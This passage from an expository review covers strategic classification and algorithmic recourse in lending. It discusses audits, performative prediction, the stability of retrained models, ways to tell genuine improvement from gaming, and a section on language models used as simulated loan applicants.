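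Naggita's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, looks at people who can both improve and game the system. It tests this on datasets. Its experiment with human participants instead examines how parents react when children are aggressive towards home devices.

### Checking what people report

A lender can also make gaming less attractive without changing its model. Estornell, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, consider applicants who can either improve or lie about their inputs. The lender can check a limited number of applications. It rejects anyone it catches lying, and they pay a fine.

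Suppose a loan is worth 40, the fine is 60, and the lender checks one in five of the applicants it is about to accept. A liar has an 80% chance of gaining 40 and a 20% chance of losing 60, so lying is worth 20 on average. Anyone who can qualify by improving for less than 20 will do that instead. In general, improving is the better choice if it costs less than the chance of a check multiplied by the sum of the loan's value and the fine.

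The lender's best policy is to give everyone it is about to accept the same chance of being checked. If it focused on suspicious applications, people who knew the policy would copy a type of application that it rarely checks. When the fine is fixed, a lender that wants only profit would choose the same policy as one that wants as many people as possible to improve. Even the profit-seeking lender would sometimes spend part of its audit budget on helping applicants improve.

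The model assumes that checks never make mistakes. *To Give or Not to Give?* points out that real checks can penalise honest people, and that subsidies avoid this because the lender doesn't have to verify anything.

Audits also catch only false information, such as an invented income. The woman who opens two cards would pass any check, because she really has them. The lender still has to choose its inputs and weights carefully to deal with changes that are true but misleading.

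### Whether the lender wants to help

Even a lender with a good model may not tell refused applicants how to improve. Olckers and Walsh (2023), in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, consider a lender that gains 1 from a profitable customer, loses 1 on an unprofitable one and gets nothing from a refusal. It can also offer recourse, which means refusing for now but setting conditions for acceptance. A profitable applicant goes on to meet the conditions with probability u. An unprofitable one always tries, and passes with probability m. If p is the chance that an applicant is profitable, the lender offers recourse only when

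m / (u + m) < p < (1 − m) / ((1 − m) + (1 − u))

If u is 0.5 and m is 0.2, this means applicants with a chance between 0.29 and 0.62. Accepting an applicant at 0.4 would lose the lender 0.2 on average, refusing her would bring nothing, and offering her recourse would bring 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.08. If m is at least as large as u, the lender never offers recourse.

The formula has two awkward consequences. First, better prediction means less recourse, because the lender is unsure about fewer people. In an illustration with 250 loan applicants, the number offered recourse fell from 94 to 59 and then to 31 as the model's predictions became more certain. Second, recourse can make some people worse off. Applicants with scores between 0.5 and 0.62 have to meet extra conditions, but would have got the loan immediately if the lender could only accept or refuse. Competition between lenders reduces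 this problem.

In this model, recourse helps the lender sort people but doesn't help anyone become a better borrower, so the model leaves out the main benefit of recourse. *To Give or Not to Give?* includes that benefit and still finds that lenders often do best by withholding recourse from most applicants. This is because each set of steps describes someone who would only just be accepted. If an applicant shares their steps, perhaps on an online forum, others can claim to match that description without taking the steps.

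Withholding the steps can make gaming worse. Applicants who would have improved had they known how may copy an accepted applicant instead. In the paper's simulations, disadvantaged groups often bear more of the burden. The paper's remedy is the subsidies described earlier, paid for by a third party such as a government. Its example is a US programme that combines small business loans with financial training.

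The lender's reason for secrecy is weaker when it can easily verify that applicants took the recommended steps. The paper suggests that a bank might offer recourse only to people whose features are hard to fake. A lender takes little risk in recommending that applicants pay off a balance if it can confirm the payment with a credit bureau, but advice to earn more may lead some applicants to exaggerate their income instead.

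## Does recourse still work once many people follow it and the model is retrained?

A lender takes little risk in telling one applicant to make a payment that it can confirm with a credit bureau. But it may give the same advice to thousands of people, who will need months to act on it. By the time they reapply, the lender may have retrained its model on records that include people who followed the advice. Whether the new model accepts the returning applicants depends largely on what the advice led them to change.

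### Models that change their own data

Performative prediction offers a general description of this loop. Write θ for the numbers that define a model, such as the weights in a score. Once the lender uses the model, applicants respond to it, and the lender's data then come from a changed population, D(θ). The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about one person's record, z. Perdomo and colleagues define a model's *performative risk* as its average loss on the population it has brought about:

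PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all. A *performatively stable* model, θ_S, meets a different condition:

θ_S = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_S)

A lender that uses a stable model and retrains on the resulting data gets the same model back. The second formula compares models on the same fixed data, whereas in the first the data change with each model the lender considers.

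Suppose a lender predicts a single default rate for a neighbourhood and sets its interest rate accordingly. If it predicted no defaults, 10% of borrowers would default. Each percentage point it adds to the prediction makes loans more expensive and raises the default rate by half a point. A lender that starts by predicting 10% will therefore see 15% default. If it retrains and predicts 15%, it will see 17.5% default. Further retraining will move the prediction towards 20%, where it matches the actual default rate and retraining no longer changes it.

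The stable prediction is 20%, but the optimal one is 0%. If defaults count as 1 and repayments as 0, predicting 0% gives an average squared error of 0.10, because 10% of borrowers then default. Predicting 20% is correct, since 20% then default, but the error is 0.16 because the lender still can't tell which borrowers will default. The optimal prediction is false, but it has a lower error because it keeps defaults low. Frankel and Kartik's lender faced the same choice, with a stable weight of 0.7 and an optimal weight of about 0.6.

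Retraining settles in this example because borrowers respond fairly weakly. If each extra point of predicted risk added a full point to the default rate, the prediction would rise by 10 points every round until it reached 100%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

ε measures how far the population can move when the model changes by one unit, which is 0.5 in the example. The other two numbers describe the loss. γ is larger when the loss rises more steeply around its best model, and β is larger when small changes in the model or the data can shift the direction of training more. In the example γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1. Each round then shrinks the gap to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of its previous size, which is half here. A weaker response also brings the stable model closer to the optimal one. But Kehrenberg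 and colleagues warn that the two can be far apart even when the population responds in a simple way.

Podimata notes that this theory assumes that the population responds smoothly, whereas strategic classification starts from what each person wants. This assumption makes the theory very general, but the evidence for it comes mostly from real records combined with simulated responses. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a series of different models. One reason is that applicants may take years to change their finances, and the lender may then wait several more years to see who defaults.

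### Advice that undoes itself

An applicant has a narrower concern than whether the model is stable. She wants the next model to accept her if she does what the lender told her to do. König and colleagues call advice *performatively valid* if it meets this condition:

L̂ᵐ(x) ≥ L̂(x), for every mix of old and new data

L̂(x) is the old model's decision about a person with inputs x, 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. L̂ᵐ(x) is the decision of a model retrained on a mix of the old records and the records of refused people who have since followed the advice. The condition has to hold for every mix, however many people have already reapplied. A stable model always meets it. A model that changes can also meet it if it still accepts everyone the old model would have accepted.

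The software company from the earlier example might advise rejected applicants to get a master's degree or to be more active on GitHub. If many of them fake the activity with an automatic tool, GitHub activity will stop predicting skill. The retrained model may then give it no weight and reject the people who followed the GitHub advice. Future models will probably still reward the degree, because it makes people better qualified.

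König and colleagues prove more generally that, for people the old model would accept, the best retrained model gives the same scores if and only if knowing who followed the advice would not help predict who is qualified. If applicants who followed the advice turn out worse than others with identical records, the retrained model has to lower the scores of everyone with those records. When no unmeasured factor affects several variables at once, scores can change for only two reasons. Either the advice tells people to change an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, or it tells them to change only causes, but which changes it recommends depends on an effect.

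They illustrate the second, less obvious reason with a numerical example. Half of the applicants have a degree. Qualification also depends on how well people work independently, which the company can't see and which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. People with a degree are qualified if they score above 0.45, and people without one if they score above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without one are active only if they are qualified. The company accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified.

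1. The company accepts everyone with a degree, since 55% of them are qualified. It also accepts active applicants without a degree. It rejects those who have neither, all of whom are below 0.55.
2. It advises the rejected applicants to get a degree. After they do, only those between 0.45 and 0.55 are qualified, which is about 18% of them.
3. Suppose that 20 of every 100 applicants with degrees have followed this advice. About 4 of them are qualified, along with 44 of the other 80.
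4. That makes 48 in 100, which is below the cut-off, so the retrained model rejects all 100.

The advice raised people's chance of being qualified from zero to 18%, but it still failed them, and it harmed the 80 applicants who already had degrees. The company used GitHub activity to decide whom to advise, so the advice reached only people who work less well independently. Once they have degrees, their records no longer show this.

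An improvement-focused method with the full equations would have calculated the 18% and not recommended the degree, while a method that relied on the average effect would have predicted 55% and might have recommended it. The example partly shows the risk of basing advice on averages.

A company could avoid the problem by leaving effects out of its model, but this might make the model much less accurate, and whoever writes the advice may not control the model. König and colleagues also identify two situations in which advice to change only causes stays valid. In one, the unmeasured influences are drawn afresh before the second decision. Their example is a patient in a closed psychiatric facility who asks to spend a day outside. The staff consider a long-term risk score and a quick test of the patient's mood, which may depend on that day's weather, so a refusal today reveals little about tomorrow.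 In the other, the relationships between the variables are simple enough, such as linear with added random noise, that the new record reveals as much about the unmeasured influences as the old one did.

Advice to change an effect fails in both situations. If patients learn to give better answers on the mood test, the test becomes less informative. The staff then rely more on the risk score and again refuse everyone with a bad score.

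König and colleagues tested the three kinds of advice in five artificial settings and one based on real data, in which a college predicts applicants' first-year grades. Each setting had one cause and one effect of the target, and the effect was easier to change. They then retrained the model on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed the advice. The table's third column is for a setting with a nonlinear relationship, and the fourth is for the college.

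| Kind of advice | What people changed | Chance that someone with a given record is qualified | Acceptance rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The effect | Fell by 70% to 100% | Fell by nearly 80% |
| Causal recourse | The effect | Fell by 70% to 100% | Fell by nearly 80% |
| Improvement-focused recourse | The cause | No change | No change |

The improvement-focused advice kept its acceptance rate in all six settings. In one setting the chance of being qualified rose, which helps applicants.

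These figures show how badly advice can fail when an effect is easy to change, but not how often this happens, because König and colleagues set up the simulation so that the first two methods would always recommend changing the effect. The simulated people also followed the advice exactly and reapplied only once. Still, the results add a practical argument for the view that only real improvement counts. König and colleagues advise decision-makers to recommend only steps that can make people better qualified, because applicants may otherwise spend time and money on steps that won't help them once the model is retrained.

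### How strongly people can respond before retraining stops settling

Avasarala and colleagues study what happens when a lender gives advice and retrains over and over. Their lender uses a linear score with inputs x and weights w. An action a is a list of direct changes to the inputs, and it has two further effects:

Δx = G_xᵀa and Δy = G_yᵀa

G_x is a table of knock-on effects among the inputs, so a rise in income may also raise savings. G_y gives the effect on the target, y. The lender recommends the action that raises the score most, net of its cost:

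a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G_x w

C is a table of costs, as in the earlier best-response formula, and κ sets how strongly people respond. Doubling κ halves the cost of every change. The advice is designed to raise the score, so it can include gaming. Causal knowledge lets the lender predict how the advice will change both the inputs and the target, and train its model on the predicted result.

Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if

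κ < γ / (βΛ), where Λ = ‖G_x‖²‖C⁻¹‖ + ‖G_x‖‖C⁻¹‖‖G_y‖

The double bars denote the size of each table. Λ is large when changes are easy to make, or when changing one input strongly affects other inputs or the target. This is Perdomo and colleagues' condition, with the strength of the response calculated from how hard changes are to make and what effects they cause.

A score with one input shows what happens when the response is too strong. Let the input be the number of accounts a person holds, measured in standard deviations from its usual average. On old data, the best weight is 1. Following the advice makes everyone raise this input by s for each unit of weight, which has no effect on repayment. If the lender used a weight of w in the last round, the best weight on the new data is 1 / (1 + s²w²).

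| Round | Weight if s = 1 | Weight if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Much later | 0.68 | Alternates between 0.87 and 0.13 |

With the stronger response, people open accounts because the weight is 0.87, but the lender's weight is 0.13 when they reapply. If accounts improved people as borrowers as much as the old data suggested, the best weight would stay at 1 however strongly people responded.

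Avasarala and colleagues tested their method on a simulated dataset, with seven inputs such as education, income and savings, and on data from 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. On the simulated data, full retraining settled quickly when κ was small but never settled when κ was 5, 10 or 15. On the Taiwanese data, it settled within a few rounds at every value they tried. Taking one small training step per round made slower but steadier progress on both datasets. Models that allowed for people's responses predicted better than one that ignored them, and their advantage grew with κ. The stable models were also close to the best ones found by a long search.

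The formal condition is far too strict to be useful in practice. It guarantees that retraining will settle only if κ is below about 0.00000001, though in the tests it settled at much higher values. The method also requires knowing what causes what. For the Taiwanese customers, Avasarala and colleagues assumed a causal graph and used another model's predicted probabilities in place of the actual defaults. By default, they made raising a credit limit ten times easier than improving a payment history. In the simulated data, the loan score formula as printed rises with the size of the loan and falls with income and savings, so the advice there means little.

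The form of the score may be another reason retraining does not settle. Everyone in this model gets the same recommendation, so everyone's inputs shift by the same amount. A constant in the score would absorb that shift and let retraining settle almost at once, but the paper's score has none. Differences in how much people respond, like those among the phone users in Kenya, are probably a greater danger to a real lender.

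### Whether accuracy is the right test

König and colleagues look at advice from the applicant's side, while Fokkema and colleagues look at the lender's side and find that recourse usually makes the lender's decisions less accurate. They distinguish a *compliant* case, in which people who change their inputs become as reliable as others who already had those inputs, from a *defiant* case, in which people change their inputs but their reliability stays the same.

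Accuracy falls in the defiant case because the lender accepts people who are still bad risks. It can also fall in the compliant case because the usual advice takes people only as far as the cut-off.

Fokkema and colleagues tested the compliant case on real datasets. On US census data, with the simplest kind of counterfactual advice, a logistic regression's error rate rose from 21% to 30%, and the error rates of the two largest neural networks rose from 16% to 38%. Some models were exceptions, including one built from decision trees, whose error fell from 15% to 5%. They suggest this may happen when a model is little better than guessing about the people it refuses. Nobody can observe how reliable the refused people would have become, so a separate model estimated it.

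However, accuracy leaves out much of what matters. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, half of whom would repay. It accepts 500, of whom 440 would repay, and refuses 500, of whom 60 would. All the refused applicants then follow the advice until they reach the cut-off, and they get loans. These figures closely match the example from Fokkema and colleagues described earlier.

| | Before the advice | After, if people become more reliable | After, if only their inputs change |
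|---|---|---|---|
| People who would repay | 500 | 690 | 500 |
| Loans repaid | 440 | 690 | 500 |
| Loans in default | 60 | 310 | 500 |
| Correct decisions | 88% | 69% | 50% |

In the middle column, accuracy falls by 19 points, but 190 more people would repay. Accuracy falls because each refusal of a bad borrower counts as a success, even though it earns the lender nothing. A cut-off at a 50% chance of repayment makes sense only if a default loses the lender as much as a repaid loan earns. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 1, the lender earns 380 before the advice, 380 after it in the compliant case, and nothing after it in the defiant case.

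The fall in accuracy is therefore a good reason to reject advice only if the advice doesn't really improve people. In the middle column, 250 more people have defaulted on loans that the lender would otherwise have refused, which is a real harm. The lender also has no financial reason to give such advice, since it only breaks even on the new customers.

A more demanding standard would help on both counts. If the advice raised the 500 refused applicants to a 95% chance of repaying, 475 of them would repay, and 91.5% of the lender's decisions would be correct. In this example, advice raises accuracy whenever it gives people more than an 88% chance of repaying, because 88% of the lender's refusals were correct. Improvement-focused recourse lets the lender set the required chance as high as 95%, though fewer people would be able to follow the advice.

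A lender that expects people to follow its advice may also change its model. Fokkema and colleagues show that the lender can often cancel the advice's effect by moving its cut-off. In the defiant case, it would then accept the same people, with the same error rate, as if it had given no advice. The advice would only have made people spend effort, as in the earlier example where the lender raised its cut-off from 600 to 640.

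In the compliant case, the same move generally makes the lender more accurate, because some customers must become more reliable before they get their loans. But the lender would have accepted those customers without recourse, and it still refuses everyone else.

Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse shouldn't be widely used unless it is beneficial nearly all the time. That is a high bar, since people without recourse are left guessing. The findings count most against advice that takes people only as far as the cut-off. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest that letting people contest decisions might serve them better, but contesting would not help an applicant whose record is correct.

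### When there are too few places

König and colleagues assume that the cut-off stays fixed after retraining. A university with 100 places can't promise that, and nor can a bank with a limited amount to lend. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, study applicants who compete for a fixed number of places and may reapply. They measure *recourse reliability*:

reliability = people who reached the old cut-off and were accepted / all people who reached the old cut-off

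Both numbers include only people whom the decision-maker had earlier refused. Suppose that the university's cut-off was 620 last year, and that 60 of the people it rejected have since raised their scores to exactly 620. This year 80 new applicants score higher than that. They take 80 places and leave 20 for the 60, so reliability is one third. All 60 did what the university advised, but 40 of them are rejected again. The cut-off is still 620, but more people are tied at that score than there are places left.

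Fonseca and colleagues simulated this over 50 rounds, with 100 initial applicants and, in each round, ten places and eight to twelve newcomers. When everyone who acted did exactly what the advice said, reliability tended to fall over time. It was close to zero when about half or more of the rejected applicants acted each round and at least nine newcomers arrived. When people made more or less progress than the advice called for, reliability varied widely. In some runs the cut-off fell, so the advice worked but people did more than they needed to.

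The simulation never retrains the model, so these failures come from competition alone. They would affect advice to improve as much as advice to game the model. The simulated applicants had only two made-up features, and their outcomes in the training data were random, so the simulation can't show what universities, employers or the applicants themselves gain when applicants become better qualified.

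Fonseca and colleagues suggest that decision-makers estimate reliability from figures they can collect, such as how many people reapply and how much they have improved. Decision-makers could then tell each person the chance that a given change will succeed by a given date and, where possible, adjust the number of places to keep the cut-off steady. A bank with a limited budget might tell the woman with the $3,000 card debt that people who pay off $2,000 have a one in three chance of a loan next year. That is much less encouraging than a list of steps to approval, but she could weigh it against her other plans. If she paid and the bank still refused her, she would at least owe $2,000 less, while two unused cards would have left her debt unchanged.

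## How to test whether a system rewards improvement or gaming

A borrower who pays off $2,000 of debt can end up with the same credit score as one who opens two credit cards and doesn't use them. To tell improvement from gaming, a lender has to find out whether people who raise their scores also repay more often.

### The traces that each leaves in the data

*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows that gaming and improvement change a lender's data in different ways. Suppose 500 of 1,000 borrowers use little of their card limit and 90% of them repay, while the other 500 use a lot of it and 50% repay. Then 250 of the heavy users reduce the share they use.

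| | Before | After, if they opened cards | After, if they paid off debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with low card use | 500 | 750 | 750 |
| Share of all borrowers who repay | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Share of low-use borrowers who repay | 90% | 77% | 90% |

The mix of inputs shifts by the same amount in both cases. If the 250 opened cards, no more people repay than before, and low card use becomes a weaker sign of a good borrower. If they paid off debt, more people repay, and low card use is as strong a sign as it was before.

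The last column assumes that nothing hidden affects both card use and repayment. But careful people may use less of their limit and repay more reliably. If the 250 are less careful than the original light users, perhaps only 75% of them will repay after paying off their debts. The overall share who repay then rises to 76%, while the share among low-use borrowers falls to 85%. So a fall in the bottom row doesn't prove gaming. The overall share is a better guide, though a recession would change it too.

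A test can overestimate a model's accuracy if it ignores how people's responses change the outcomes being predicted. Horowitz and Rosenfeld used a spam dataset with simulated user responses, and altered one feature so that increasing it improved a user's outcome up to a point and worsened it beyond that. A model built to resist gaming pushed some users past that point. A test that assumed outcomes stayed fixed would have put the model's accuracy at 91.2%, but its true accuracy was 84.0%.

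### Why past records seldom settle the question

A lender sees repayment only for the applicants it accepted, a problem researchers call *selective labels*. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), testing credit models on approved applicants gives a misleading picture of how accurate and fair the models are for everyone who applies. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender and estimated how many of its new loans would go bad. The estimate was about 1.4% when based on past approvals and 21% when based on a representative set of applicants.

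This makes it hard to fill in the table above. The lender had refused most of the people who adapt, so it has no "before" figure for them. Afterwards it sees repayment only for those who adapted enough to get a loan.

Kozodoi and colleagues propose a way to estimate the missing outcomes. The lender uses an existing score to guess which refused applicants would have repaid, draws many random sets of outcomes that fit those guesses, and averages the model's performance over them. On real loan data, this cut the typical error in the estimated share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. The method is good for choosing between models but a poor test for gaming, because if applicants have inflated the score used to fill the gaps, the estimates will be inflated too.

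Hidden causes are the other difficulty. A woman who finds a steadier job may pay off her credit cards and also become more likely to repay her next loan. The lender's records would show lower debt followed by better repayment even if paying off the cards made no difference. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that applicants also probably use information the lender lacks when they decide whether to accept a loan offer. An applicant who takes the loan may therefore differ in reliability from one with the same record who turns it down.

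### Checks that need only the model

A lender can learn a lot by running its model on altered records, without any repayment data. It might start with the reasons in its refusal notices. Lenders often choose these with SHAP or LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, check whether changing those inputs could get the applicant approved:

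1. For each input, list the values that the person could move to. Nobody can choose a new age, for example, and someone whose account history grows by two years must also get two years older.
2. Run the model on each of the resulting records.
3. Calculate the share of those records that the model accepts. This is the input's *responsiveness score*.

In one of their examples, a model refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. It would accept her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so that input scores 1. Age scores 0.

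Cheon and colleagues applied this to public lending datasets, using up to four reasons per refusal, as in a typical US notice. On a dataset of home equity credit, a simple model refused 56.1% of people. Of those, 41.0% could get approved by changing one input and 36.8% only by changing several at once. The other 22.2% could do nothing to get approved. Of the explanations based on SHAP, 77.3% included no input that would have changed the decision by itself, as did 92.7% of those based on LIME. Leaving out inputs that nobody can change reduced the SHAP figure only to 70.3%.

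Telling people which input could change a decision may not help them unless they also know which values would work. On another dataset, one person was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have accepted her at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100, and changing it would have got him approved only if he earned at least 581 less.

The check covers only the prediction, so it counts any change that leads to approval, including a new credit line that does not improve the person's ability to repay. A lender that has decided which inputs are causal can also count the refused applicants for whom the system rewards only gaming, because they can get approved only by changing proxies.

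The score also treats every possible change as equally likely, but people usually make the easiest one. A lender can therefore compare the easiest change that would get an applicant approved by its model with the easiest change that would make the applicant a good risk. The formulas given earlier for counterfactual explanations and improvement-focused recourse find these two changes, respectively. If the first takes far less effort than the second, applicants have a strong reason to game the model.

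### Simulating applicants who probe the system

The same comparison can show what query access would add. The lender creates simulated applicants who test the model before they act:

1. Take the records of refused applicants. List the changes open to each person, how hard each change is, and whether it affects repayment.
2. Allow each simulated applicant a fixed number of queries, such as none, five or fifty.
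3. Let them try out changes and then make the easiest one that the model accepts.
4. Count how many end up gaming for each number of queries.

The woman with a $3,000 debt and a $5,000 limit needs to get her share down to 30%. If her refusal notice mentions only her balance relative to her limit and she can't query the system, she may simply pay off $2,000. With two queries, she could find that paying off $1,500 is enough, and that opening one new card with a $5,000 limit is also enough, since $3,000 is 30% of $10,000. The queries could therefore lead her to game the system by opening a card instead of improving her finances by paying down her debt.

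If the lender's model instead required a debt of $1,500 or less, whatever the credit limit, opening more cards would not help her. By querying the model, she would learn only that she could pay off $1,500 instead of $2,000. The lender could publish that rule with much less worry, although its customers would pay down their debt only as far as the cut-off.

This test is inexpensive and harms nobody, but it depends on the lender's judgement about how hard each change is to make and whether it affects repayment. It also shows what determined people could do, which may be more than most people will do. In the Kenyan experiment, real phone users gamed a public rule much less than the researchers' model predicted.

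### Language models as stand-in applicants

Simulated applicants might behave more like people if a language model made their choices. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes how researchers already use language models as "silicon samples" in place of survey respondents. They give the model a short description of a person, and the model generates that person's likely answer. Whether short descriptions can produce realistic answers is still an open question.

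In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) tried something close to this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings: hiring, loans, law school admissions, personal income and public assistance. Without seeing the decision rule, the models advised each person on how to divide their effort among the inputs. Xie and colleagues then compared the results with the best response that theory predicts for someone who knows the rule.

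In the law school setting, advice from the language models raised the average score by 0.072 to 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.081 from the best response. In the loan setting, their advice raised it by 0.002 to 0.010, compared with 0.095 for the best response. The best response put most of the effort into increasing the number of property loans, which the researchers had classed as a proxy. The language models mainly recommended lower debt, lower card use and a higher income.

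Whether this advice made the simulated borrowers more reliable depended on how the researchers defined reliability. When they treated the lender's own simple model as the truth, with proxies having no effect, the advice made borrowers slightly less reliable. When they used a neural network instead, GPT-5's advice raised borrowers' chance of repaying by 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the best response. A lender running such a simulation would also have to choose how to define reliability.

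The study is good evidence about people who follow a chatbot's advice, and a lender should expect many applicants to do that. It is weak evidence about people who decide for themselves, because Xie and colleagues compared the language models with a theory, not with real applicants. Results may also depend on which model the researcher picks. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) mentions earlier work in which different models gave significantly different responses to the same written description of a person. The Kenyan experiment recorded how real people responded to known payments, so a researcher could check the simulation by offering simulated phone users the same payments and comparing their responses.

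### Learning causes by changing the rule

Simulations can't show whether the lender is right about which inputs are causes, so it has to see what happens when real people change their inputs. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) shows that people's responses to a score can provide this information. Its example is a university whose records show that students do better if they had good grades at school, or if their parents drove an expensive car to the visit day.

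If the university gives weight to cars, families will rent expensive ones, cars will stop predicting success, and the university will give them less weight the next time it updates its formula. If it gives weight to grades, students will study harder and do better at university, so grades will keep their weight. Bechavod and colleagues prove that, for a linear score, regular retraining finds the true effect of every input that enough people have changed.

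If nobody changes an input, its effect remains unknown, and ordinary retraining can get stuck. In one example, the first version of a score favours one of two inputs, so everybody works on that one. The retrained score then gives no weight to the other input, although its true effect is twice as large as the first's, and nobody ever has a reason to change it. The proposed solution is to choose, from all the models that fit the data equally well, one that gives a lot of weight to an untried input. A lender might not want to do this with real loans.

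The method also needs people to make real changes. If applicants invent higher incomes, income will seem not to predict repayment, even though a real pay rise would help them repay. And it assumes that no hidden cause affects both the inputs and the outcome.

Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, drop the assumption about hidden causes. They use the rule itself as an *instrument*, which is something that affects the outcome only by changing the inputs. The lender varies the weights at random from one group of applicants to the next, and then does three calculations:

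1. Estimate how much each input changes when its weight goes up.
2. Estimate how much the target changes when that weight goes up.
3. Divide the change in the target by the change in the input.

In the earlier two-input score, a weight of 1 on debt led people to pay down a third of a unit and raised the target by 0.2, so each unit paid down raises the target by 0.2 ÷ ⅓ = 0.6. The same weight on accounts led people to add two units but didn't change the target, so each added unit raises it by 0 ÷ 2 = 0. Careful and careless people are equally likely to face each set of weights, so hidden differences between them don't distort the result. When several inputs affect each other, the lender does the same calculation with matrices.

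Harris and colleagues tested this on simulated applicants based on the records of 1,000 students. In the simulation, scores on the SAT, the US college admissions test, had no effect on college grades, but disadvantaged students started with lower scores and got lower grades. Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised a student's college grade average by about 0.05. The instrument method's estimate approached the correct value, zero, as the number of applicants grew to 5,000.

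The method goes wrong if the rule affects the target in some other way. If a lender also used the score to set interest rates, for example, some loans would become easier to repay, whatever borrowers had done about their debts. The method also goes wrong when people respond by changing something the decision-maker can't see. In Shavit and colleagues' insurance example, it would attribute to new cars the effect of the more careful driving that follows.

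Harris and colleagues also assume that people know the rule and respond to it rationally, that the score and the true effects are linear, and that the decision-maker sees every outcome. A lender would have to solve the problem of selective labels separately. Varying the weights at random may also give similar people different decisions. Smaller variations are less unfair, but the lender needs many more applicants to detect their effects.

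### Ranking organisations that submit many records

Some inputs come from organisations, such as brokers who send a lender hundreds of applications. In *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024), Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues developed a way to find the organisations that game most. Their main example is private US health insurers, which the government pays more for patients with more diagnoses. Some insurers report unjustified diagnoses, which costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year.

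Auditors can't simply investigate the insurers that report the most diagnoses, because some insurers have sicker patients. Suppose that 5% of one insurer's patients have a condition but it reports 10%, while 12% of another's have it and it reports about 14%. The second insurer reports more, but the first games more. Nobody can calculate the exact amount of gaming without knowing the true rates, but Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it is possible to rank the insurers:

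1. Fit a model that predicts whether a patient will get the diagnosis, based on the patient's characteristics and which insurer they have.
2. Take two insurers and use the model to predict how often each would report the diagnosis for the same patients.
3. Treat the one with the higher rate as more willing to game. Repeat this for every pair, then sort the insurers.

They tested several versions on 20 simulated organisations with 500 records each. When the organisations served very different populations, an auditor who followed the best version's ranking would have found 86% of the five worst offenders with seven audits. A method that looks for unusual records found 52%, because gamed records may not look unusual. Ranking by reported diagnoses alone did worse than a random order when the populations differed most. When the populations were alike, the version that had done best did no better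 than the search for unusual records.

The evidence from real data is much weaker. Private insurers' records are hard to get, so Chang and colleagues used 37,893 people in Medicare, the US public health insurance system for older people. They treated each state as one organisation, ranked the states using diabetes diagnoses, and compared the ranking with 104 statistics about healthcare in each state. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which fits the suspicion that profit encourages gaming. But only one of the five was statistically significant, and with 104 statistics, about five would pass that test by chance.

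The method attributes every remaining difference between organisations to gaming, so an insurer whose doctors are better at finding diabetes would appear to be gaming. Some organisation will also always rank highest, even if none is gaming much. Chang and colleagues suggest running the method alongside existing audits for a while without acting on its results. A lender could use it in the same way to decide which brokers to check, but the method can't be used to assess an individual applicant who submits a single record.

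### A trial with real loans

The most direct test is to give some people advice and see whether they become better borrowers. Suppose a lender randomly chooses which of a large group of refused applicants get advice on raising their scores. Six months later, it updates everyone's score and lends to a random share of each group, regardless of score.

| | No advice | Advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
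| Predicted repayment | 70% | 82% | 12 points |
| Observed repayment | 70% | 73% | 3 points |

The advice raised the average prediction by 12 points but repayment by only 3, so a quarter of the gain was real improvement and the other 9 points came from gaming.

Choosing at random who gets advice deals with hidden causes, since people who find a steadier job are equally likely to be in either group. Offering loans at random deals with selective labels. If the lender made loans only to people who had reached its cut-off, it would compare those whom the advice had helped to reach it with a few who had done so without advice. The lender should also offer loans to people who ignored the advice or never reapplied, because the advice may affect who comes back. Some people will turn the loan down, so the lender needs to check that about the same proportion do so in each group.

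Detecting a real gain of 3 points takes a lot of loans. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the repayment rate and d is the difference the lender wants to detect. With the factor of 16, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.03, n is 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.0009, or about 3,700 loans per group. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take about nine times as many.

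Even with 3,700 loans in each group, the result would be rough. The margin of error on the 3 points is about 2 points either way, so the real share of the gain could be from about 8% to 42%.

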